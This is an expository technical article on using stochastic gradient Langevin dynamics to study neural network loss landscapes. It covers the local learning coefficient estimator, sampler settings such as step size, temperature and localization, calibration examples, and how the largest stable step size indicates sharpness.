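# Stochastic samplers as diagnostics of loss landscape geometry

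## Sharp, flat and degenerate minima, and how a sampler explores them

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is an algorithm for randomly sampling a model's parameters. It takes small steps against the gradient of a loss, as in ordinary neural network training, and adds a calibrated amount of random noise to each step. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) proposed it as a way to estimate uncertainty from datasets too large for older sampling methods. More recently, researchers have started the algorithm at the weights of a trained network, let it move around nearby, and used its behaviour to infer what the loss looks like around those weights.

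### The loss landscape

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does at a particular setting of the weights. If a network had only two weights, one could plot the loss as a height above a plane and see hills, valleys and basins. Researchers also use the word "landscape" when a network has d weights and the loss is a function on a d-dimensional space. Training moves the weights downhill to some low point, written w*.

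There are two loss landscapes. The training loss is an average over the n training examples, while the population loss is an average over the whole data distribution. Most of the theory concerns the population loss, but a sampler can use only the training loss. The gap between them affects the choice of temperature, as discussed later.

The slope is zero at a minimum, so its local shape is described first by the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian's eigenvectors give d perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along each one. For example, a move of length s in a direction with curvature 10 raises the loss by about 5s². A minimum is sharp if its largest eigenvalue is large, flat in a direction where the curvature is small but positive, and degenerate if some eigenvalue is exactly zero. At a degenerate minimum, the second derivatives don't fully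 determine the local shape, which also depends on higher powers of the displacement.

Three simple losses illustrate different kinds of minima. The loss w², with a single weight, has second derivative 2 everywhere. The loss w⁴ has second derivative 12w², which is zero at the minimum, so it is much flatter there. At w = 0.1, w² has risen to 0.01 but w⁴ only to 0.0001. Both have a single lowest point, at w = 0. The loss u²v², with two weights, is zero wherever u or v is zero, so its minima form a cross of two lines. Away from the centre of the cross, the loss curves upward across each line and stays level along it. At the centre, every second derivative is zero. Crosses like this arise in networks because weights in successive layers multiply one another. For example, a two-layer network that outputs u × v × x for an input x, and whose target is always zero, has this loss up to a constant factor.

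Degeneracy is normal in neural networks. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) summarises many earlier measurements, which found a few large eigenvalues and a vast majority that were zero. Measurements can only show that an eigenvalue is zero to within numerical precision, but *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that some are exactly zero for a class of ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. At the points it analyses, symmetries force a number of zero eigenvalues that grows as the square of the network's width, whatever the data. With GELU, a smoother kind of unit, the guaranteed number grows only in proportion to the width.

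Training does not always end at a minimum. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight language model on a standard text dataset and found very large negative eigenvalues, which means the loss could still fall steeply in some directions. The estimate is only indicative, because it used ten iterations of an approximate method and text that may differ from the model's training data. It is still a reason to check whether a final checkpoint is a minimum before treating it as one.

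### The local posterior

A sampler needs a distribution to sample from. The local posterior gives each setting w of the weights a probability density proportional to

exp( −nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w*|² ),

where the loss is the training loss. The first term comes from Bayesian statistics. If the loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the data, as the common training losses are, then β = 1 gives the usual posterior, the distribution that describes which weights remain plausible after n examples. A smaller β spreads the distribution out, as heat spreads out the positions of a particle in a well, and β therefore has the name inverse temperature. In the formula it appears only in the product nβ, and it is convenient to apply the name to the product. The larger nβ is, the more closely the distribution hugs low loss.

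The second term pulls the chain back towards w*, with localization strength γ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a soft substitute for a hard boundary around the starting point. Without it, a chain in a degenerate landscape could drift along a valley floor indefinitely and end up sampling some other region.

For example, the loss ½(10w₁² + 0.1w₂²) on three weights has a minimum at zero, with curvatures 10, 0.1 and 0. With nβ = 1000 and γ = 1, the local posterior splits into three independent bell curves, one for each weight. The precision of each (one over its variance) is nβ times the curvature plus γ, which gives 10,001, 101 and 1, so the standard deviations are about 0.01, 0.1 and 1 (own calculation). The posterior is a hundred times narrower in the sharp direction than in the degenerate one, where only the pull γ confines the weight.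 Elliott and Murfet (2026) state in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that, in general, the distribution spreads furthest along directions in which the loss rises most slowly. This rule also covers minima with no curvature, such as that of w⁴. At nβ = 1000 and without the pull, the standard deviation is 0.10 for the loss w⁴ and 0.022 for w² (own calculation).

### From Langevin dynamics to SGLD

Nobody can compute the local posterior of a large network directly, since that would mean integrating over billions of dimensions. Langevin dynamics gets round the problem with a random motion. In the form that Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, use, a point W moves according to

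dW = ½ × gradient of log density(W) × dt + dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of many small independent jolts. Under fairly mild conditions a point that moves in this way for long enough spends time in each region in proportion to the region's probability. Averages along the path then stand in for the impossible integrals.

A computer has to take finite steps. Over a short time ε the Brownian term contributes Gaussian noise of variance ε, and for the local posterior the gradient of the log density is −nβ times the loss gradient, minus γ(w − w*). Substituting both, and using a small random batch of examples for the loss gradient, gives the update rule of SGLD:

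new w = w − (ε/2) × [ nβ × minibatch loss gradient + γ(w − w*) ] + √ε × standard Gaussian noise.

The loss gradient moves the weights downhill, with a strength set by nβ. The term γ(w − w*) moves them back towards their starting point w*, more strongly the further away they are. The noise moves them at random, with equal strength in every direction whatever the shape of the loss. The first two terms scale with the step size ε, while the noise scales with √ε, and this difference makes the rule a sampler. In a direction where the posterior has precision p, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − εp/2. For small ε, this reduces the variance by a fraction εp, while the noise adds ε to it. The two effects balance when the variance is 1/p, which is the posterior variance. If the noise were twice as strong, or if the factor ½ were missing, the chain would settle to a distribution of the wrong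 width.

In the three-direction example, with ε = 0.0001, the noise in each step moves every weight by about 0.01. The gradient term removes half of any displacement in the sharp direction, 0.5% in the flat one and 0.005% in the degenerate one (own calculation). The same ε therefore produces very different motion in the three directions. Welling and Teh noted that some dimensions may have vastly larger curvature than others and suggested rescaling the step for each.

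Minibatching adds a second source of noise, which the formula for the posterior does not contain. Welling and Teh noted that the injected noise has variance ε at each step, while the minibatch noise has variance proportional to ε² because the gradient is multiplied by ε/2. The injected noise therefore dominates when the steps are small enough, and how small they must be depends on the data. In the three-direction example, the ratio of minibatch variance to injected variance is 25σ²/b, where b is the batch size and σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient along the given direction (own calculation). With a batch of 500, the injected noise would dominate only if σ² were well below 20.

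In the original algorithm the step size ε shrinks towards zero, so the minibatch noise and the error from finite steps both fade. Work on loss geometry usually keeps ε fixed, so neither fades entirely. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) shows that the resulting bias is proportional to the step size to leading order. Part of this bias comes from the gradient noise, and part remains at every batch size. For a quadratic loss, the second part raises the chain's variance from 1/p to 1/p divided by (1 − εp/4). This makes the variance a third too large in the sharp direction of the example, and at most 0.3% too large in the other two (own calculation).

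Proofs that SGLD converges generally assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, but Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that losses with degenerate minima often violate this assumption. They cite a theorem that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. The loss w⁴, with gradient 4w³, is an example. At nβ = 1000 and ε = 0.0001, a step that starts more than about 3.2 from the minimum lands farther away on the other side, and the next step overshoots by more (own calculation). But the posterior at these settings has a standard deviation of 0.10, so a chain that starts at the minimum has practically no chance of getting that far in a run of realistic length. Something similar may explain why local sampling works in larger models, though Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the explanation as an open problem.

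### Counting low-loss weights

The Hessian describes a regular minimum well, meaning an isolated minimum where every eigenvalue is positive. To compare degenerate minima one needs a measure that does not rely on second derivatives. The usual one counts how many weight settings near w* are almost as good as w* itself. Let δ be a small permitted excess loss (much of the literature writes ε for it, which here is the step size), and let V(δ) be the volume of the nearby weights whose population loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than δ. As δ goes to zero,

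V(δ) ≈ c × δ^λ × (−log δ)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Lau and colleagues adapted this law to a single minimum from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which treats models with degenerate minima. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many weight settings are nearly as good as the best.

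For the three small losses the volume takes only a line or two of calculus.

| Loss | Weights with excess loss below δ | Volume | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | w between −δ^(1/2) and δ^(1/2) | 2δ^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | w between −δ^(1/4) and δ^(1/4) | 2δ^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| u²v², with u and v between −1 and 1 | a cross with arms that narrow outwards | 4δ^(1/2) + 2δ^(1/2) × (−log δ) | 1/2 | 2 |

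At a regular minimum in d dimensions, the low-loss weights fill an ellipsoid whose axes have lengths proportional to δ^(1/2), so its volume is proportional to δ^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Curvature affects only the constant c, which Hitchcock and Hoogland give as one over the square root of the Hessian's determinant. A very sharp regular minimum and a very flat one therefore have the same λ. If one of the Hessian's eigenvalues is zero, its determinant is also zero and this formula for c breaks down. In the three-direction example, the degenerate weight has no effect on the loss and contributes nothing to the exponent, so λ = 2/2 = 1, compared with 3/2 for a regular minimum with three weights.

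The loss u²v² is zero on a cross formed by the lines u = 0 and v = 0. It has λ = 1/2, whereas a regular minimum with two weights would have λ = 1. Its volume formula includes a logarithm because the arms of the cross hold more volume than the power law accounts for.

A general recipe exists for more complicated losses, but it is rarely feasible in practice. The resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry, guarantees coordinates in which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂) × ... The change to these coordinates stretches volume by a product of powers with exponents h₁, h₂ and so on. Then λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) across the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For w⁴, k = 2 and h = 0, so λ = 1/4. For u²v², both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information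 Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) works through a neural network model with three weights a, b and c and excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, and obtains λ = 3/4, half the regular value.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, call the local learning coefficient, λ, a kind of fractional dimension. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights well enough to halve an already small error. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. For example, measuring a weight in different units can multiply its curvature by a hundred without changing λ.

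### Estimating the LLC from the average loss

Measuring a volume in a million dimensions is hopeless, but the average loss of a sampler contains the same exponent. Suppose that m = 1 and that the pull towards w* is weak enough to ignore. The volume of weights with excess loss between x and x + dx is then proportional to x^(λ−1) dx, the derivative of x^λ. The local posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβx). The mean excess loss is therefore

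∫ x × x^(λ−1) × exp(−nβx) dx ÷ ∫ x^(λ−1) × exp(−nβx) dx = (1/nβ) × Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ) = λ/nβ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which satisfies Γ(λ+1) = λΓ(λ). Multiplying by nβ gives λ. Hence the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss along the chain − loss at w*).

At a regular minimum, each direction contributes ½ whatever its curvature, because a steeper loss narrows the posterior by just enough to compensate. In the three-direction example, the sharp direction contributes 0.49995, the flat one 0.495 and the degenerate one nothing. The total is 0.995 (own calculation), slightly below the true value of 1 because of the pull.

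This outline ignores the difference between training loss and population loss. Watanabe handled it by requiring the temperature to satisfy β = β₀/log n, where β₀ is a positive constant, usually set to 1. Since β falls as n grows, the random difference between the two losses affects the distribution less and less. But β falls slowly enough that nβ still grows without limit, so the distribution keeps concentrating near the minimum, where the volume law holds. With β₀ = 1, the value nβ = 1000 in the example corresponds to about 9,100 training examples.

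Convergence under this condition is slow. The estimate has a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)), by Watanabe's theorem. If the model can represent the true distribution and λ = 1, the leading part of this error has a standard deviation of at most 0.23 at 9,100 examples and at most 0.19 at a million (own calculation from the theorem). This leading part vanishes at regular minima and at some others.

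Multiplicity also slows the approach to λ as nβ grows. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, used w² and u²v² as test cases. Both have λ = 1/2, but Cai noted that the practical target for u²v² is below 1/2 at nβ = 10,000. For weights confined to the square in the table, the exact average, which a perfect sampler would return, is 0.39 at nβ = 1000 and 0.41 at nβ = 10,000 (own calculation).

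Real samplers take steps of finite size, which biases the LLC estimate. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of this bias as an open problem. The quadratic case can be solved, and there the bias can be considerable. With ε = 0.0001 and full gradients, an infinitely long chain in the three-direction example would give 1.16 instead of 0.995, and nearly all of the excess comes from the sharp direction (own calculation).

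The estimator also assumes that w* is a local minimum and is at least as degenerate as nearby points with the same loss. Watanabe's theorem applies to a bounded region, but the Gaussian pull does not confine the sampler to one. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull leaves λ unchanged under suitable conditions on γ.

Evidence from small networks suggests that minibatches, at least, do little to distort LLC estimates. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses full gradients and a standard accept-or-reject correction, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units. The two samplers gave nearly the same estimates for training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

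### Four signals in a sampling run

Besides the average loss, four features of a chain's behaviour depend on the landscape. The step-size limit, the largest ε at which the chain stays bounded, may indicate the curvature of the sharpest direction. The mixing time, the number of steps before the chain's position no longer depends on where it started, may indicate flat or degenerate directions, where the restoring force is weak. Drift, a persistent trend in the loss or the weights, may indicate that w* was not a minimum or that the chain is still spreading along a valley. The amount of filtering a trace needs before only steady fluctuation is left may indicate how much of its movement comes from slow directions or minibatch noise.

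## Setting up a sampling run around a trained network

All four signals depend on the sampler's settings as well as on the loss. A chain may take thousands of steps to settle because a valley is flat or because the steps are tiny. Attributing the behaviour to the landscape therefore requires choosing the settings deliberately and reporting them. The choices interact, but it makes sense to start with the weights that may move, the inverse temperature and the localization strength, because these determine what the sampler measures. The other settings mostly affect accuracy and the amount of computation.

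### Which weights may move

The sampler usually updates every weight, but it can instead update a single layer or attention head and hold all other weights at their trained values. It then explores a slice of the landscape through w*, and its output describes only that slice. In the three-direction example, holding the first weight fixed removes the sharp direction. The largest precision falls from 10,001 to 101, which permits much larger steps, and the LLC estimate falls from 0.995 to 0.495 (own calculation).

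Restricting which weights the sampler can move can also reveal a signal that is invisible when it samples the whole network. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the motion of colliding particles. At successive checkpoints, they estimated how the average loss over the local posterior would respond if the data contained more collision force. When only the attention heads could move, this response changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions, but it showed no such change when all the weights could move.

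### Inverse temperature

Watanabe's condition with β₀ = 1 gives nβ = n/log n, high enough to keep the chain near the minimum. But according to the practical guide in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), the step size has to shrink as n grows to keep the update stable, and eventually the gradient term suppresses the injected noise. The run then needs larger batches and longer chains.

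The guide therefore uses nβ = m/log m, where m is now the batch size, not the multiplicity. For batches of 100, which the paper used with its language models, this gives about 22, compared with about 72,000 for n/log n with a million training examples (own calculation). But at the lower value the chain spreads over a wider region, so its average loss may reflect features well away from w*, and Watanabe's theorem no longer guarantees that the estimate approaches λ.

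### Localization strength

The local posterior's precision in a direction of curvature h is nβh + γ, so the loss and the pull contribute equally when h equals γ/nβ. For a quadratic loss, such a direction adds ¼ to the LLC estimate instead of ½, and flatter directions add less (own calculation). The ratio γ/nβ is therefore a rough threshold below which directions add little to the estimate. In the three-direction example, the threshold is 0.001, far below the flat direction's curvature of 0.1. Raising γ from 1 to 100 would raise the threshold to 0.1 and lower the estimate from 0.995 to 0.745 (own calculation).

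This is a reason to keep γ small, but a weak pull may let the chain escape to a region of lower loss. Lau and colleagues warn that the LLC estimate can then turn negative. They note that a stronger pull helps, but one that is too strong overwhelms the gradient signal. For troublesome cases, they recommend γ values between 1 and 10. The transformer guide gives no fixed range and recommends the smallest γ that keeps chains from escaping.

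The choice of γ matters when comparing studies. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the LLC of one trained model repeatedly, changing only the sampler settings. The estimate varied linearly with the logarithm of γ at every step size tested. A quadratic loss would produce this pattern if its curvatures were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, because each tenfold increase in γ would suppress about the same number of further directions (own calculation). In such a landscape, an LLC estimate means little without the values of γ and nβ used to obtain it.

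### Batch size and minibatch noise

Large batches cost more per step, while small ones add more minibatch noise. Let C be the variance of a single example's gradient along some direction. If a batch of m examples is a small part of the dataset, its average gradient has variance C/m, and the minibatch noise in each step has variance ε²(nβ)²C/(4m). This is small beside the injected noise when

ε(nβ)²C/(4m) is well below 1.

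When the condition fails, the chain runs hotter than intended. On a quadratic loss, if R is this ratio, the chain's variance along the direction is 1 + R times what it would be with full gradients. When the pull is negligible, this is equivalent to lowering the inverse temperature from nβ to nβ/(1 + R). The LLC formula still multiplies by the nominal nβ, so the estimate is too high. Because C differs between directions, the heating does too, and no single corrected temperature can undo it.

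In the three-direction example, suppose that the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model fits the data distribution exactly. By a standard identity, C then equals the curvature in each direction. With batches of 500, R is 0.5 in the sharp direction and 0.005 in the flat one, and the LLC estimate rises to 1.50, compared with 1.16 for full gradients and 0.995 for a perfect sampler. Batches of 5,000 would lower it to 1.20 (own calculation).

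The condition also explains why a high nβ requires large batches. Even if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/nβ to keep the chain stable, the ratio still grows in proportion to nβ/m. Raising nβ from 22 to 72,000 would then require batches over 3,000 times larger to keep the ratio the same (own calculation).

Papers differ on how much batch size matters. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) notes that samplers of this family are often sensitive to it. It proposes an update in which minibatch noise enters only the off-diagonal elements of the step's covariance, so the noise correlates the moves of different weights without enlarging them. However, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* found that batch size had a negligible effect on LLC estimates for small regression transformers, within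 the range tested. Those experiments used nβ ≈ 67 and ε = 0.0003, which gives a ratio of only 0.0003C at the usual batch size of 1,024 (own calculation), so minibatch noise hardly mattered there unless C was very large.

To check a real network, one can compute the loss gradient at w* on a few dozen separate batches. The variance of each component across batches estimates C/m. The software documentation page *Sampler Health Checks* suggests keeping the ratio of gradient noise to injected noise between about 0.1 and 1, and the chain's variance between 0.8 and 1.2 times its target. If the first ratio compares variances, the second condition is stricter, because on a quadratic loss it allows a ratio of at most 0.2.

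### Step size, burn-in and chain length

Lau and colleagues found the step size, ε, to be the most important setting. If ε is too small, the chain barely leaves w* and the LLC estimate stays near zero. If it is too large, the chain overshoots in sharp directions, which inflates the estimate, and at still larger values the chain diverges. The usable range depends on the network. For deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, they reduced ε from 5 × 10⁻⁷ at around a thousand weights to 2 × 10⁻⁸ at around a hundred million, and lengthened the chains from 10,000 to 50,000 steps to compensate.

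The chain starts at w*, normally the lowest-loss point it will visit, so without burn-in the early losses pull the average down. Lau and colleagues advise running until the loss trace is flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. In their experiments, they discarded the first 90% of each chain. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives 100 to 500 burn-in steps and 200 to 1,000 draws as typical. In the three-direction example, the loss settles within 500 steps. The degenerate weight has by then reached only 5% of its final variance (own calculation), but this doesn't show in the trace because the weight does not affect the loss.

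A longer chain reduces random error, but by less than the same number of independent draws would, because successive draws are correlated. It also takes more compute and gives the chain more time to escape the region around the trained network. If the chain escapes, a shorter run can prevent this, but it may explore too little of the region.

### Number of chains

Running several independent chains gives a standard error for the estimate and a way to check each chain against the others. Four to eight chains are common, although the transformer guide used ten for its regression models and twenty for its two-layer language model. Agreement between chains can mislead, because they all start at w* and will agree closely if they have barely moved.

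To compare checkpoints, the guide resets the random seed before each estimate, so every checkpoint receives the same sequence of injected noise and the same batches. This smooths the curve of LLC estimates over training without changing its overall shape. It doesn't make any single estimate more accurate, so a smooth curve is not evidence of small errors.

### Plain or preconditioned sampler

The plain sampler uses the same step size ε for every weight, and the sharpest direction limits how large ε can be. RMSProp-SGLD, the usual alternative, keeps a running average v of each weight's squared minibatch gradient and replaces that weight's ε with ε/(√v + s), where s is a small stability constant. The rescaled step size applies to the gradient, the pull and the noise. Weights with small gradients therefore get larger step sizes, up to ε/s.

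*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that RMSProp-SGLD worked better than plain SGLD on a small deep linear network, and was not very sensitive to the averaging rate or to s within a certain range.

The plain sampler has an advantage for measuring geometry because its step-size limit and mixing time relate directly to the curvature of the loss. With preconditioning, they also depend on v and s. Preconditioning also does not always help, because it rescales each weight separately and so cannot even out differences in curvature between directions that combine many weights.

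### A worked calibration

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe a calibration from start to finish in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights to infer a linear rule from examples in the input, and wanted LLC estimates they could compare across training runs and checkpoints.

They tried a grid of values for ε and nβ on a few runs and checkpoints, with 1,000 draws after 500 steps of burn-in. For each nβ they plotted the LLC estimate against ε, marking the chains that diverged, and looked for a plateau where the estimate no longer depended on ε. Among the settings on a plateau, they chose the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to n/log n, and then the largest ε, to keep the chains short. They used loss traces at these values to set the burn-in and chain length. They settled on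 nβ = 30, ε = 0.00005 and γ = 0.01, with batches of 1,024 and 8 chains of 4,000 steps, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each chain.

The plateau is a good criterion because the local posterior does not depend on ε, so a correct estimate cannot either. The table shows the same sweep over ε for the three-direction example, with nβ = 1000, γ = 1 and full gradients. The entries are the expected LLC estimates for chains of two lengths, after discarding the first third of each chain (own calculation). A perfect sampler would give 0.995.

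| Step size ε | 1,500 steps | 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 0.000003 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 0.00001 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| 0.00003 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.0002 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.0005 | diverges | diverges |

The longer chain has a rough plateau between ε = 0.000003 and ε = 0.00003, but the shorter one has none. At 0.00003 the shorter chain gives almost the right value, but only because two errors cancel: the flat direction has not settled, and overshooting inflates the sharp one. A sweep with short chains can therefore miss a plateau that longer chains would show. The largest ε on a plateau allows a shorter run but also overshoots the most.

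At the settings of Carroll and colleagues, the minibatch condition holds easily, since the ratio is about 0.00001C. The pull has almost no effect, because it would need about four million steps to act and each chain has 4,000. In a degenerate direction, the length of the run, rather than γ, limits the chain to a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with 10 for the local posterior (own calculation).

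Most of the traces looked stable, and a numerical comparison of early and late draws supported this. But sampling had not converged at some final checkpoints from runs with few distinct training tasks. Carroll and colleagues still used one setting for all checkpoints to keep the comparison fair, and called the choice a compromise.

### Inspecting the traces

Hitchcock and colleagues give the clearest checklist for judging a run by eye. In a healthy run the loss rises above its value at w* and levels off into random oscillation about a stable mean. They reject a setting if the traces

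- have large spikes,
- do not level off,
- have significant autocorrelation, meaning that neighbouring values resemble each other too closely, or
- level off at different values in independent chains.

They swept the step size, nβ and γ on logarithmic scales at several checkpoints until one setting passed at all of them. If none did, they increased the number of steps or the batch size. After the final runs, they inspected the traces again at every checkpoint. Including several checkpoints is important because, according to the transformer guide, settings that behave well at the end of training may diverge earlier.

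None of these criteria involves the quantity that Hitchcock and colleagues wanted to estimate, which makes it harder to tune the sampler towards a desired answer. But more than one setting may meet the criteria, and the researchers did not systematically study how much their results would change between such settings. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* offers some reassurance for a toy model. It compares the sampler's predictions of how removing a training example would change the loss with the results of actually removing it. The correlation between the two changed smoothly with ε, β and γ.

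A second plot shows the running LLC estimate, which averages the excess loss from the first step up to the current one. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* uses it to identify three common failures. If the estimate explodes, the gradient term is too large, and the remedy is to reduce ε or nβ. If the estimate is still climbing when the chain ends, ε is too small or the chain is too short. If the chain escapes to a better optimum, the pull toward the trained weights is too weak. Because the running average includes the burn-in, it levels off later than the loss.

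### Settings for a nine-billion-parameter model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled around a reward model built on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B to find out how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's losses on a benchmark. A reward model scores responses by how well people are likely to judge them. The table compares the paper's choices with those of Carroll and colleagues and with those Hitchcock and colleagues made for two models, the particle model and a larger transformer that learned which lattice patterns contain a connected path from bottom to top.

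| | Carroll and colleagues | Hitchcock and colleagues, particles | Hitchcock and colleagues, lattices | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 2.65 million | 0.43 million | 14.8 million | 9 billion |
| Sampler | plain | RMSProp | RMSProp | RMSProp |
| ε | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| nβ | 30 | 1,385 | 50 | 300 |
| γ | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 50,000 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 | 256 | 16 |
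| Chains | 8 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Steps per chain | 4,000 | 2,000 | 10,240 | 3,000 |
| Steps discarded as burn-in | 2,500 | 1,800 | 9,728 | none listed |
| γ/nβ (own calculation) | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.01 | 167 |

The last row varies by a factor of 500,000. On the Gemma model, only directions with curvature above about 167 outweigh the pull, so the sampler explores a very small region in which most directions probably look alike. But the strong pull makes the run feasible. With the stability constant of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used, a weight with negligible gradient has a step size of 10⁻⁶ once v has settled. The pull then removes 2.5% of the weight's displacement at each step, and the weight reaches its full spread of about 0.0045 within about a hundred steps. With γ = 1, reaching full spread would take millions of steps (own calculation).

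Minibatch noise is unlikely to matter here, even with a batch of 16. With RMSProp-SGLD, the ratio of minibatch to injected variance is at most about ε(nβ)²√v/4, which is 0.002√v at these settings. For the ratio to reach 0.1, √v, the typical size of a single weight's minibatch gradient, would have to exceed 40 (own calculation).

The computation took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Wang and colleagues recorded 100 draws per chain, 30 steps apart, and evaluated the loss of every training pair at each draw. That makes about 30 million evaluations, while the sampling steps processed only 192,000 pairs (own calculation). Because evaluating a draw takes far more computation than the steps between draws, spacing the draws out adds little to the total and makes them less alike. An LLC estimate needs only the average loss, so it takes much less computation.

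### What the DevInterp library records

Instead of writing their own sampler, researchers can use *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), a Python library that runs SGLD on language models and, with a custom loss function, on some other models. Its LLC function returns the mean estimate, the estimate for each chain and a loss trace that covers every step, including the burn-in. These outputs are enough for most of the trace checklist. The sampling function also saves the loss of every token to disk, so researchers can reuse one run for several analyses. They can restrict sampling to a layer, an attention head, the feed-forward part of a layer (its MLP) or the embeddings.

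The library's example call uses a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30, 4 chains and 200 draws. The documentation warns that all sampling is sensitive to such settings, so these values are a starting point for a sweep. An earlier version, *DevInterp* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), described LLC estimation as "more of an art than a science".

The documentation lists only losses and quantities computed from them as outputs, so a user who wants to study drift or mixing in the weights has to record the weights separately. Storing every weight at every step is impractical for a large network, but the distance from w* and the displacement along a few fixed directions take almost no space.

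## What the largest stable step size says about sharpness

In the calibration table for the three-direction example, the chain gave a finite LLC estimate at ε = 0.0002 and diverged at ε = 0.0005. On a quadratic loss, an exact formula relates the step size at which the chain starts to diverge to the curvature of the sharpest direction, so one can raise ε until the chain diverges and calculate the sharpness from that step size. On other losses, the largest stable step size depends on more than the curvature at the minimum, and some samplers have no clear limit.

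### The chain on a quadratic loss

Take one direction with curvature h and measure the weight w from the minimum, so that the loss is ½hw² and its gradient is hw. With full gradients, the update rule becomes

new w = r × w + √ε × standard Gaussian noise, where r = 1 − εk/2 and k = nβh + γ.

Here k is the precision of the local posterior. Each step multiplies the displacement by r and adds fresh noise, so after t steps the initial displacement has shrunk or grown by a factor r^t. It shrinks only if r lies between −1 and 1. When k is positive, r is always below 1, and the other condition gives the step-size limit:

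ε < 4/k.

Below the limit, the variance V settles at the value that a step leaves unchanged, V = r²V + ε. Solving for V gives

V = ε/(1 − r²) = (1/k) × 1/(1 − εk/4).

The quantity εk/4 is the step size as a fraction of the limit. The chain's variance is a third too large at a quarter of the limit and twice the correct value at half the limit.

In the three-direction example, k is 10,001, 101 and 1, and the corresponding limits on ε are about 0.0004, 0.04 and 4. All three weights share one ε, so the sharpest direction sets the limit for the whole chain. The table shows how that direction behaves as ε rises, and the LLC estimate for all three directions together (own calculation). A perfect sampler would give an LLC estimate of 0.995.

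| Step size ε | Fraction of the limit | r | Variance ÷ correct variance | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.0002 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| 0.0003 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 2.50 |
| 0.00036 | 0.90 | −0.8 | 10 | 5.50 |

At step sizes up to half the limit, the chain returns towards the minimum without overshooting. Above half the limit, r is negative and the weight tends to jump from one side of the minimum to the other. Past the limit, each jump is larger than the last.

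Solving for the curvature gives h = (4/limit − γ)/nβ. The two step sizes in the calibration table, 0.0002 and 0.0005, put the sharpest curvature between 8 and 20, and further trials between them would narrow the range around 10. A single stable run is enough to give an upper bound. Carroll and colleagues used ε = 0.00005 and nβ = 30, so under the quadratic approximation their stable chains imply a sharpness below about 2,700 (own calculation). The bound is loose because they chose the step size for accuracy, not to find the limit.

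The conversion depends on three conditions. First, the chain must be long enough, because a short chain makes the limit look too high and the loss too flat. At 1% above the limit, the displacement grows by only 2% per step and needs about 350 steps to grow a thousandfold (own calculation). Second, the pull must be weak compared with nβh, or the limit mostly reflects γ. Third, k must be positive in every direction. Where the curvature is below −γ/nβ, r exceeds 1 and the chain keeps moving away from w* in one direction at every step size. An overshooting chain instead alternates between sides of w* and becomes stable when ε is reduced.

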